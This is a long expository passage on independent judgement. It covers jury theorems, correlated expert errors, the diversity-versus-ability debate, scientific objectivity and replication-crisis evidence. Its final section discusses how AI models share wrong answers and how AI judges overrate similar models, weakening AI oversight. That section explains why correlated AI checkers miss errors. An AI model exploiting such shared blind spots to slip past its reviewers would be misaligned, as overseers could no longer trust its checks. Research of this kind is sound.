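The majority of a group can be right less often than a single member. If every judge is right 99 percent of the time on half of the questions and 40 percent of the time on the other half, a single judge is right 69.5 percent of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only about half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a condition that rules such cases out. Questions on which judges have a 60 percent chance of being right must be at least as common as questions on which they have a 40 percent chance, and the same must hold for 70 and 30 percent and every other such pair that adds up to 100. Under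 this condition, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, although even a huge group will be wrong when the evidence misleads most of its members.

### Common causes

Judges can make the same mistakes without ever meeting. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. If one juror thinks he is innocent, that is evidence that the day is sunny, which makes it more likely that the next juror thinks he is innocent too, even though neither has influenced the other. Researchers in one field share more important causes than the weather, such as data, instruments, textbooks and statistical methods.

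A theorist could try to restore independence by looking only at cases in which the common causes are the same, such as trials on sunny days. But Condorcet's theorem then requires each juror to be right more often than not on sunny days, and the jurors may not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension. Holding more of the common causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but makes it less plausible that in every case each juror is more likely to be right than wrong.

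A large group can be reliable even if its members' judgements are somewhat correlated. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) reports Krishna Ladha's 1992 proof that very large majorities remain reliable if the average correlation between voters is small enough. It also shows that this can hold when people influence their friends, as long as the network is not too densely connected. In a field of 10,000 scientists who each pick up mistakes from ten colleagues, most pairs share no mistakes. An error in a textbook that all 10,000 have read is more dangerous, because they can all pick it up. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2004 that if all voters rely on a few unreliable sources, even a very large group is no more reliable than those sources.

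Scientists have an advantage over jurors because they can produce new evidence. If many chemists run their own experiments to find out whether a liquid contains a certain molecule, each experiment adds information. But the liquid's acidity or a shared batch of bad chemicals might spoil every test.

Physicists once shared an error about the speed of light, the quantity Peirce used as his example of how measurements converge. In 1941 the American physicist Raymond Birge combined the best recent measurements and got 299,776 kilometers per second, with an uncertainty of 4. New methods after the Second World War gave about 299,792, which is higher by four times his stated uncertainty. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff discussed this case in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) and found that physicists had often understated the uncertainty of their measurements. One possible reason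 is that experimenters look hard for mistakes when their result differs from the accepted one and stop looking once it agrees. Their results can then be wrong in the same direction even if they use different instruments.

In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and biologists accepted this for more than thirty years. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan published much clearer images that showed 46. They mentioned that some colleagues had earlier broken off a study of human liver cells because they kept counting 46 and could not find the other two. These colleagues had made a correct observation of their own, but took it for a failure because everyone else believed the number was 48.

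### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate when judges estimate a number and the group takes the average. Suppose there are n judges, that each one's error has variance σ² (a measure of its typical size), and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

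σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

If r is zero, the variance of the average is σ²/n, which shrinks toward zero as the number of judges grows. If r is positive, the variance shrinks only toward rσ², because averaging removes the part of the error that differs from judge to judge and leaves the part they share.

An average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of judges:

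m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

At a correlation of 0.3, ten judges count as 2.7 independent ones, a hundred count as 3.26, and a thousand count as 3.33. The effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.01, a thousand judges count as only 91. At a correlation of 1, any number of judges count as one, like the three teams that tested a well with chemicals from the same batch. Clemen and Winkler (1985) call such upper limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) say in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

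Human experts' judgements are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In another study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60.

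A correlation between estimates is not the same as a correlation between errors, because two good judges will partly agree simply by both being close to the truth. Robin Hogarth published a formula in 1978 that allows for this. If ρ is the average correlation between the judges' estimates, and v is the average correlation between a judge's estimates and the truth, then the correlation between the group's average estimate and the truth is

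v√(n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Averaging the forecasts of two staff members at *Time* would raise the correlation with the truth by 12 percent, and averaging all 13 would raise it by 26 percent. Averaging the forecasts of an unlimited number of similar colleagues would raise it by only 29 percent.

Broomell and Budescu explain these high correlations with a model in which every expert sees the same pieces of information but weighs them in her own way. They find that the correlation between experts' judgements depends most on how strongly the pieces of information are correlated. For example, suppose two doctors see the same two test results. One gives the first test twice the weight of the second, and the other does the opposite. If the tests are uncorrelated, the doctors' estimates still have a correlation of 0.8. If the tests have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the estimates rises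 to 0.93. Experts who disagree about which evidence matters more can therefore be nearly interchangeable.

A less accurate expert can therefore be a better addition to a group. Suppose the first expert's errors have a variance of 1. Averaging her estimate with that of an equally accurate colleague whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with hers reduces the variance to 0.9. If the colleague's errors instead have twice the variance of hers but are uncorrelated with them, averaging reduces it to 0.75.

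Judges can, however, gain more from shared information than they lose by becoming less independent. Discussion makes judges more alike, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that it usually makes them better informed too. If three independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. If they shared a document that made them always agree and be right 90 percent of the time, they would count as a single judge, but that judge would be more accurate than the independent majority.

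### Does diversity beat ability?

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page are responsible for the best-known argument that a group can gain more from variety than from talent. Part of it is an identity that Page calls the diversity prediction theorem. If several people predict a number and the group's prediction is their average, then

group's squared error = average individual squared error − average squared distance of the predictions from their mean

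Suppose the true value is 100 and three people predict 80, 110 and 140. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. Their predictions average 110, and the squared differences from that mean are 900, 0 and 900, which average 600. Subtracting 600 from 700 gives 100, which is the group's squared error, since its average of 110 is wrong by 10. This subtraction always gives the group's squared error, because each person's error is the group's error plus her difference from the mean, and those differences add up to zero.

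A more varied group is not necessarily more accurate, since changing a prediction usually changes both terms of the identity. If the third person predicts 170 instead of 140, the spread rises from 600 to 1,400, but the group's squared error also rises, from 100 to 400. Variety does not remove a shared error either. If all three original predictions were 50 higher, the spread would still be 600 and the group would be wrong by 60. Comparing the predictions reveals how much they differ, but not how far they are all off in the same direction.

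In 2004, Hong and Page made a stronger claim about problem solving, that "diversity trumps ability", and supported it with a theorem and a computer simulation. In the theorem, solvers look for the best of a finite number of solutions. Each solver starts somewhere and moves to a solution that is at least as good, but sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best one. Wherever one solver gets stuck, some other solver can find an improvement. Group members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. Under these assumptions, a large enough group picked at random will outperform an equally large group of the individually best solvers.

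In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem was false as stated, because a solver who leaves one solution might only reach another of the same value. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this problem. She then argued that the repaired theorem is trivial, using dice to explain why.

Suppose there are six different solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick each solver at least once, and a group containing all six always finds the best solution, because another solver can take over whenever one gets stuck. If we instead roll the die 10,000 times and keep the fifty best solvers, they will almost certainly all be copies of the same one. The theorem assumes that a group of copies does no better than one copy alone, so it is unsurprising that the mixed group wins. Thompson objected that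 an employer cannot hire fifty copies of her best applicant, and that ten people painting a house would not all paint the same wall, as ten copies of one algorithm would. The assumption is less strange for copies of one AI model, though even they need not behave identically.

In Hong and Page's simulation, 2,000 places are arranged in a circle, each with a random height. A solver searches for higher places using three different step lengths between 1 and 20, in a fixed order. A solver with steps 12, 4 and 13 checks the place 12 ahead and moves there if it is higher, then does the same with 4 and 13, and repeats the cycle until no step leads higher. There are 6,840 possible solvers, and ten picked at random did better together than the ten best individual solvers.

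Thompson reproduced this result but denied that diversity explained it. Hong and Page had measured how different two solvers are by comparing their lists position by position. Thompson built groups that were as diverse as possible on this measure, and they did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades.

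Her own data suggest a different explanation, which is that the random group had more step lengths to try. In the one group of each kind that she printed, the ten best solvers use ten different step lengths between them, while the ten random solvers use 19. A group working in relay gets stuck at a place only if none of its steps leads higher. When heights are random, this is true of one place in 11 for a group with ten step lengths and one in 20 for a group with 19, so the random group has about half as many places to get stuck. Hong and Page's measure of diversity doesn't capture this, because it counts 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different although they contain the same steps. The groups it rated most diverse could therefore have had little variety in the steps they could take.

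A published reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, but finds considerable value in her discussion of randomization. Even if the theorem is valid, it can provide little support for policy, because its assumptions already contain most of its conclusion. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* lists several philosophers who have applied the result to scientific communities, where nobody can check the assumption that somebody will always be able to take over when the others are stuck.

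The simulation does illustrate how the best individuals can make a poor team if they have the same blind spots. Whether those shared blind spots outweigh their ability depends on the task. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more than ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

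### How biased people can form an objective community

On the misleading questions in the first table, about 20 of the 101 judges still have the right answer. A vote wastes what they know because they are always outnumbered, but they might persuade the others if they could explain their reasons. The American philosopher Helen Longino made this kind of criticism the basis of scientific objectivity in her book *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990).

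Longino argues that data alone do not determine which theory they support. Scientists connect the two through background assumptions, some of which reflect social values. One of her examples is the chipped stones that archaeologists find at early human sites. Anthropologists who assumed that hunting by men drove human evolution saw the stones as tools for killing and butchering animals. In the 1970s others proposed that women's gathering had been at least as important, and that the stones fit this account too, since women could have used them to prepare plants. A researcher who assumes that hunting drove human evolution will find it hard to notice her assumption if all her colleagues share it.

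For Longino, objectivity is a property of communities, and a community is more objective the better it meets four conditions. It needs recognized places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and shared standards that critics can appeal to. Its members have to respond to criticism, so that their beliefs change over time. They also have to treat each other as intellectual equals, so that no view wins because its opponents lack power. A group with varied biases fails the third condition if it ignores its critics, while a group whose members all share a bias will have no criticism of that bias to respond to, however attentive they are.

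Nineteenth-century research on skulls shows what can happen when a field excludes the people most likely to object. Many anatomists believed that women were less intelligent than men because their brains were smaller. The French surgeon Paul Broca weighed hundreds of brains and found that men's were 181 grams heavier on average. He knew that women also have smaller bodies, but he saw little need to work out how much of the gap this explained, since he took it as known that women were less intelligent. Women could seldom study or publish in the field. Alice Lee, a British mathematician, was an exception. In 1898 she measured the heads of 35 anatomists at a meeting in Dublin, estimated their skull capacities and ranked them by name, with some of the most eminent near the bottom.

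Merton's universalism requires scientists to ignore who makes a claim when they judge it. Longino can accept this and still insist that it matters who takes part, because different people will question different assumptions. One objection to her account is that if more variety always made science more objective, astronomers should recruit people who think the Earth is flat. Part of the answer is that her conditions apply to critics too. Someone who rejects the shared standards, or never responds to replies, is not offering the kind of criticism she values. But the two sides often disagree about which of them has stopped listening.

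Miriam Solomon, another American philosopher, relies less on discussion. In *Social Empiricism* (2001) she calls anything that inclines a scientist toward a theory a decision vector. Some are empirical, such as being impressed by data one has collected oneself, and others are not, such as pride, ambition or loyalty to a teacher. Solomon asks how these influences are distributed across the community, rather than asking scientists to rid themselves of them. The empirical ones should favor each theory in proportion to its successes, and the others should be spread equally among the theories so that they cancel out.

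Solomon's main example is continental drift. Geologists who worked in the southern hemisphere had seen for themselves how closely the rocks and fossils of different continents match, and were more inclined to believe the continents had moved. Alexander du Toit, one of Kitcher's examples of a scientist who held out, was South African. Geologists elsewhere gave more weight to the evidence they knew best. Experience biased the two sides differently, so both theories had people working on them. Solomon thinks a community should agree on one theory only when that theory has all the empirical successes, so she does not regard consensus as a goal in itself.

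Solomon's conditions are hard for working scientists to use. A historian can list the influences on geologists of the 1930s, but it is unclear how much national pride would balance a given amount of deference to a famous professor. Members of a field are also least likely to list the biases they all share. Longino's conditions are easier to check, since an outsider can find out whether a field publishes criticism, who is allowed to make it, and whether anyone changes their mind.

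## How often criticism and replication correct published mistakes

An outsider can check some of Longino's conditions by counting. Researchers have repeated several hundred published studies, mostly in the social sciences. Others have tracked whether scientists stop citing a paper after a replication fails. Merton's norm of organized skepticism requires the community to test every claim, but it doesn't assign the job to anyone, so each step of correction depends on somebody having a reason to act.

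In a hypothetical study, a psychologist has 50 students solve puzzles in a blue room and 50 in a white room. The color makes no difference, but by luck the students in the blue room do better. The gap is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. She believes the result, writes it up honestly and sends it to a journal.

### Getting into print

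The journal's editor and reviewers could stop the paper, but a fluke looks the same as a real effect in a manuscript, and journals favor positive results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 90 percent of the results reported in a sample of 200 papers from those fields were statistically significant.

A preference for positive results can fill journals with false findings even if nobody cheats. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and their studies detect a true effect half the time. They get 50 correct positive results. One in twenty of the 900 false ideas also gives a positive result, which adds 45 false ones. If journals print only positive results, 45 of the 95 printed findings are false.

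Reviewers could probably catch some of the results that fail to replicate. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, found that researchers' beliefs about which results would replicate were strongly related to which ones did. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, suggest that reviewers knowingly apply lower standards to interesting results, but say their data can't establish the cause.

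### Checking the same data

The easiest way to check a paper is to redo the analysis with its data, but the data are often unavailable. SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, brought together 865 researchers to assess papers published from 2009 to 2018. They found data for only 24 percent of 600 papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). They redid the analysis for 143 papers and at least approximately reproduced the published result for 74 percent. The figure was 91 percent when the original researchers had shared both data and code, and 38 percent when the SCORE team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

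A researcher who has the data still has to decide how to analyze them, for example whether to adjust for students' grades or exclude those who gave up early. In a 2018 experiment, Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and their colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

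That experiment used a single dataset. Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five analysts independently reanalyze the original data for each. Other researchers then judged whether the reanalyses were statistically appropriate. The Center for Open Science gives these results:

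| Outcome of the reanalyses | Share |
|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original | 34% |
| Effect size within 0.2 standard deviations of the original | 57% |
| Same conclusion as the original | 74% |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% |
| Opposite effect | 2% |

Human analysts often get a different number when they analyze the same data, and about a quarter of the time they reach a different conclusion. These rates are the human standard for judging how much AI agents vary on the same task. If the disagreements were spread evenly over the studies, at least one of five analysts would dissent in 78 percent of cases, since 1 − 0.74⁵ is 0.78. The disagreements probably cluster in the studies with the weakest evidence, which would make the true figure lower and a dissent more informative.

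However, exposing the blue-room finding as a mistake would require new data. The students in the blue room really did solve more puzzles, so most sensible reanalyses of the original data would find a benefit.

### Repeating the study

*Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* (2024) describes replications as very rare, at least in the behavioral sciences. The priority rule gives scientists little reason to replicate published work. A researcher surveyed for *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) said that when a replication confirms the original study, "in some sense the credit goes to the original study designer". Another called replication a lot of work that was "very unlikely to pay off for a researcher". Respondents also complained that papers leave out details needed to repeat the work.

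Most likely, therefore, nobody will ever repeat the blue-room study. In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012), the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis used the term "unchallenged fallacy" for a false finding that nobody has tried to replicate, and "perpetuated fallacy" for one that a replication has wrongly confirmed. He thought the two kinds together might make up most of the circulating evidence in several fields, including many areas of psychology.

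Few scientists repeat studies on their own initiative, so the best evidence comes from large replication projects. For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. It used the original materials when it could get them and samples meant to be large enough to detect the reported effects. Results were statistically significant in 97 percent of the original studies but only 36 percent of the replications. On average, the effects in the replications were half as large as those in the original studies.

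Weak results might have been confined to psychology journals, so Camerer and his colleagues tested 21 social-science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* from 2010 to 2015. They tried to repeat the most important significant result in each. They had the original authors review their plans, registered the plans in advance and used samples about five times as large as the originals, but only 62 percent of the results replicated. The team estimated that real effects were, on average, 71 percent as large as the original papers had reported.

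SCORE's replications are the newest and broadest. Tyner and his colleagues drew papers at random from 54 journals in fields such as economics, education and sociology. Willing researchers with the right skills were harder to find, and the team completed replications for 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers. They tested 274 claims from these papers by collecting new data or using existing data that the original authors had not used. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan beforehand.

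| Project | What it repeated | Significant, in the original direction |
|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, 2015 | 100 psychology studies | 36% |
| Economics project, 2016 | 18 laboratory experiments | 61% |
| Camerer and colleagues, 2018 | 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* | 62% |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers in the social and behavioral sciences | 49% |

In SCORE, about 10 percent of papers gave a significant result in the opposite direction when replicated, and 40 percent gave no clear effect. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 means that one quantity accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in another, while 0.10 means 1 percent. Success rates ranged from 42.5 percent in economics to 63 percent in education, but each field had too few papers to show that any was really better. Outside the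 social sciences, The New York Times (2026) reported that fewer than half of the results held up when a team repeated 50 cancer-biology experiments on animals and cells.

### What a failed replication proves

The replication rates in the last table depend on what counts as success, so they don't show that about half of published findings are false. Tyner and his colleagues applied 13 definitions of success to the SCORE results and got rates from 29 to 75 percent. The lowest rate came from asking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. A real effect can fail this test if the original study exaggerated its size. The highest rate came from pooling the new data with the old, which is a generous test because the original data count as part of the evidence.

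A replication can also miss a real effect. The typical SCORE replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original paper had reported, but only about a 64 percent chance of detecting one half that size. Original papers tend to exaggerate effect sizes, so some of the failures surely involve real effects that are in the direction originally claimed but much smaller.

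Mistakes in replications can also go uncorrected. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* reports that several replications by the Open Science Collaboration had problems with their data. By its account, the original authors found the problems and wrote responses, most of which are posted online with the replication reports, but the project never changed the reports' status from "failed" to "invalid" or "inconclusive".

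A successful replication does not prove the original explanation right either, because it can repeat the original study's faulty measure. A second thousand biopsies with Palmer's stain, for example, would have had the same fault. The replication rate measures how often new data give the same result, not how often the explanation is right.

### Getting the failure published

If a graduate student repeats the blue-room study with 500 people and finds no effect, she has a result that many journals don't want. Researchers in the computing education survey said that others often expect a replication to confirm the earlier work, and that one that doesn't can be particularly hard to publish.

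Romero found in simulations that researchers can keep repeating an experiment and still settle on a wrong value. He varied social conditions, including how much money researchers had for large samples and whether negative results were published.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the error can be when negative results stay out of print. Let d be the true effect of a blue room, measured in standard deviations of students' scores, and let s be the standard error, the typical size of a study's random error. With n students in each room, s is √(2/n). If journals print a study only when it finds a significant benefit, the printed studies average

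d + s × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), where z = 1.96 − d/s

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z.

| True effect | Average of printed studies, 50 students per room | Average of printed studies, 1,000 students per room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If journals publish only positive results, the graduate student's study goes unpublished. With 50 students in each room, a reader who averages the published studies then gets almost the same answer whether the blue room has no effect or a small benefit. Larger samples reduce this problem, but it remains unless journals also publish the negative results.

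Where a failed replication appears also affects whether people believe it. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports three experiments in which people were told about a finding and then about a failed replication. Belief in the finding fell sharply when the failed replication appeared in the same journal as the original and when the original authors admitted they were wrong.

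Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) report in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* that comments on earlier papers made up more than 10 percent of the papers in the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, in the 1980s, but only 2 or 3 percent in recent years. Orley Ashenfelter, a former editor of the journal, told them that comments earn fewer "points" when universities decide whom to promote. Robert Moffitt, another former editor, mentioned the months of argument that follow a negative comment. The journal also asks the author of the original paper to referee the comment.

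Rohrer and colleagues persuaded 13 psychologists to explain in writing why they had lost confidence in one of their own published findings. A wider survey suggested that this loss of confidence is common and that researchers rarely make it public, so a psychologist may have stopped believing a published finding years ago without readers knowing.

### Whether readers notice

If the graduate student does get her failed replication published, other researchers can stop relying on the blue-room paper. Counting citations is the usual way to measure whether they do.

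Serra-Garcia and Gneezy counted citations of 80 papers from the three older projects in the table of replication rates. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The gap was about 16 citations a year, and it did not change significantly after the failures became public. Only 12 percent of later citations of the failed papers mentioned the failure.

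Carol Ting (2024), in a letter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, objected that this analysis seems to treat every nonsignificant replication as proof that the original result was a false positive, which the Open Science Collaboration had warned against. The citation gap may also not be general. *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) found that a paper's citations were unrelated to its replicability, but that findings that attracted media attention were less likely to replicate.

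Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, report the most encouraging result. They followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number predicted from its earlier trend. They estimated that citations fell by 14 percent, from 24.1 to 20.8 a year, and that the decline grew with time. If 12 percent of the remaining citations mention the failure and none did before, approving citations fell by about 24 percent.

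These two results conflict less than they seem to. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had only about a year of citations after the *Nature* and *Science* replication failures. Clark and her colleagues counted citations to the end of 2022, and had almost three times as many papers that failed to replicate as the other team had papers in total. A slow decline is easier to see in the larger and longer dataset. But Clark and her colleagues had no comparison group of papers that nobody had tried to replicate, and they acknowledge that something else, such as a general change in psychologists' standards, may have caused part of the decline.

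Criticism seems to work less well in economics. Ankel-Peters and his colleagues found 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published from 2010 to 2020. After a comment appeared, the original paper received an average of 74 citations a year and the comment received seven. Even in three of the field's most respected journals, only 41 of 205 references to the original papers also cited the comment. The team saw no drop in the original papers' citations, even when the comment raised serious problems. They relied on graphs rather than a statistical test, but they note that Tom Coupé and Robert Reed's econometric study of 204 replications also found no citation penalty.

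Part of the explanation may be that the people who most need to read criticism don't see it. In *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) studied over 3,000 letters criticizing papers in *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and the *Physical Review* journals. The critics mostly targeted prominent papers, where an error would do the most harm, but their letters had no detectable effect on how often other scientists cited those papers. Specialists in the same area cited the letters, while researchers in more distant fields cited the original paper and missed the criticism. A classroom designer who cites the blue-room study could miss criticism of it in the same way.

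Correction can be fast when a claim matters enough to other scientists. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Several laboratories immediately tried to repeat the experiment and failed, and within three years annual citations of the paper had fallen by 72 percent. Anyone who confirmed the claim would have shared in a major discovery, so the priority rule gave scientists a reason to replicate it. Few scientists would interrupt their own research to test a minor claim, such as one about the color of a room.

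### Retraction

A journal can also retract a paper, declaring that readers should no longer rely on it. Journals mostly do this for misconduct or major errors. The blue-room paper reports honest data from a properly run study, so it would almost certainly not be retracted.

Retraction works better than criticism, though far from perfectly. In *Self-correction in science*, Kühberger, Streit and colleagues (2022) compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with as many similar unretracted papers. Citations of the retracted papers fell from about five a year to two, while citations of the others rose from four to five. They estimated that retraction reduced citations by about 60 percent and concluded that retracted papers "often live on".

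The way news travels is one reason retractions don't reach everyone who heard the original claim. In a model by LaCroix and colleagues, people in a network hear a false claim and may later hear that it was retracted. They pass on the retraction only to people who believe the claim, since nobody else would care. Everyone stops passing on news after a while, so some people hear the claim but never the retraction. Surprisingly, a late retraction works better in the model than an early one, because more people have heard the claim by then and the retraction can spread by more routes.

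Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) predicted in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* that famous findings would be easier to retract than obscure ones. They matched 5,256 retracted papers with others from the same journal, year and discipline that had as many citations. The more citations a paper had before its retraction, the more it lost afterward. It also tended to lose a larger proportion of its citations, although the differences between some groups were too small to be sure of. Papers with no citations before retraction did not fit the pattern. Retractions of well-known papers also got more attention online. Errors in little-read papers each do less damage, but they will probably go uncorrected.

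### Is the replication movement itself self-correction?

In 2021 the psychologists Simine Vazire and Alex Holcombe judged peer review and university misconduct committees, which people usually cite as science's self-correcting mechanisms, to be inadequate. They argued that a field earns trust by being open about its data and methods and by visibly criticizing its own work, both of which an outsider can check. They thought psychology and biomedicine fell far short, especially on criticism. Ioannidis had likewise argued that correction depends on efficient, unbiased replication.

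In science's defense, scientists discovered these problems themselves. Psychologists repeated experiments from their own field, published the embarrassing results in *Science* and started to change how they work. Clark and her colleagues suggest that recent replication efforts may be making science more self-correcting, and the falling citations in their sample give this some support.

Many researchers used to assume that a significant result in a good journal would usually hold up, and replication projects have corrected that important belief. They have done much less to correct individual findings. SCORE's replications covered 164 of the 3,900 papers in the program's sample. They came out in April 2026, eight to 17 years after the papers they tested, and scientists had been building on those papers all that time. The replication movement also doesn't show that the old incentives were working,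 since much of it is an attempt to replace them.

One of the replacements is the registered report. Before anyone knows a study's result, reviewers judge its plan and the journal agrees to publish the study. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens reported in 2021 that 96 percent of the ordinary psychology papers they sampled supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but a gap that large suggests that negative results that used to go unpublished are now being published, which is the change that Romero's simulations indicate is needed.

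Journals have also become stricter about data. The *American Economic Review* made data sharing mandatory in 2005, and since 2018 its publisher has employed a data editor whose team checks that the code for every accepted paper reproduces the results. In SCORE, papers in economics and political science were more likely to have data available, and their results were easier to reproduce. It is still unclear whether reforms have made findings more likely to replicate. The Center for Open Science says only that they might have, since SCORE's papers all date from 2018 or earlier. Within that period, Tyner and his colleagues found no significant change from year to year.

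The credit researchers get for replication is changing more slowly. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) endorses earlier proposals that leading journals print short reports on attempts to replicate influential studies and that authors cite replications alongside the originals. It also describes the Replication Games, workshops where teams check published papers and share authorship of a joint article about the results, so participants get a publication whatever they find.

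## Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Replicating a study is useful because the second laboratory might not repeat the first one's mistake. A researcher can use AI to check an AI model's answer by asking the same model again, another model from the same developer, or a model from a different developer. The check can catch a mistake only if the second answer sometimes differs when the first is wrong. Most measurements of shared mistakes compare different models. There is less evidence about repeated answers from one model, the comparison that matters most for copies.

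### Counting shared wrong answers

Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because two good models agree mostly when both are right. Suppose two models each get 80 percent right on a test with four options per question. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64 percent of the questions and they will choose the same wrong option on about 1 percent, so they will agree on about 65 percent.

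In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) instead counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. Two models that choose at random among three wrong options will match one time in three. The data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on the same multiple-choice questions. Stanford University runs one, called Helm, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, runs the other. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, so models seldom match by chance.

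| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, expected by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 60% | 42% |
| Added if both models come from one company | 2 points | 7 points |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | no data | 8 points |
| Added if both are well above average in accuracy | 13.5 points | 5 points |

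The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. "Well above average" means one standard deviation above the mean. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

Models from the same company share more errors than models from different companies, but the difference is only a few percentage points. Some pairs agree far more than average. When two of Meta's models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time, probably because Meta built one of them on the other. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was more than 99.8 percent, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A researcher who used one of these two models to check the other's answers would catch few of its errors.

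More accurate models may share more errors because they no longer make careless ones. The questions they still get wrong may be those with a tempting wrong answer that they all choose. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, since two models that both gave the right answer would count as sharing an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and better models may choose those more often.

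The measure also leaves out how often the second model is right when the first is wrong, because it covers only cases where both are wrong. In those cases, different answers would at least warn the researcher that something is wrong, but a high match rate means she seldom gets that warning.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, counts agreement on right answers too, but corrects for the agreement that the models' accuracy would produce by chance. The correction is

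(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models, each 80 percent accurate, that agree on 80 percent of four-option questions would score (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. This example uses only the models' final choices, but CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can detect that two models were nearly undecided between the same two answers.

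### When one model grades another

Researchers often use one AI model to grade the answers of others. Kim and colleagues tested how shared errors affect the grades by using one model's answers as the answer key.

In an invented example, a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and gets the other 40 questions wrong. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, the judge accepts the weaker model's answer whenever it matches its own. If that happens 60 percent of the time, the judge accepts 12 wrong answers and gives the model a score of 72 instead of 60. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, the score would be about 67.

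The judges in Kim and colleagues' data overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because a judge cannot recognize a right answer to a question it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues also cite a related finding by Goel and colleagues that AI judges favor models similar to themselves. An AI reviewer is therefore likely to miss errors it would have made itself.

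### Hard questions or shared flaws?

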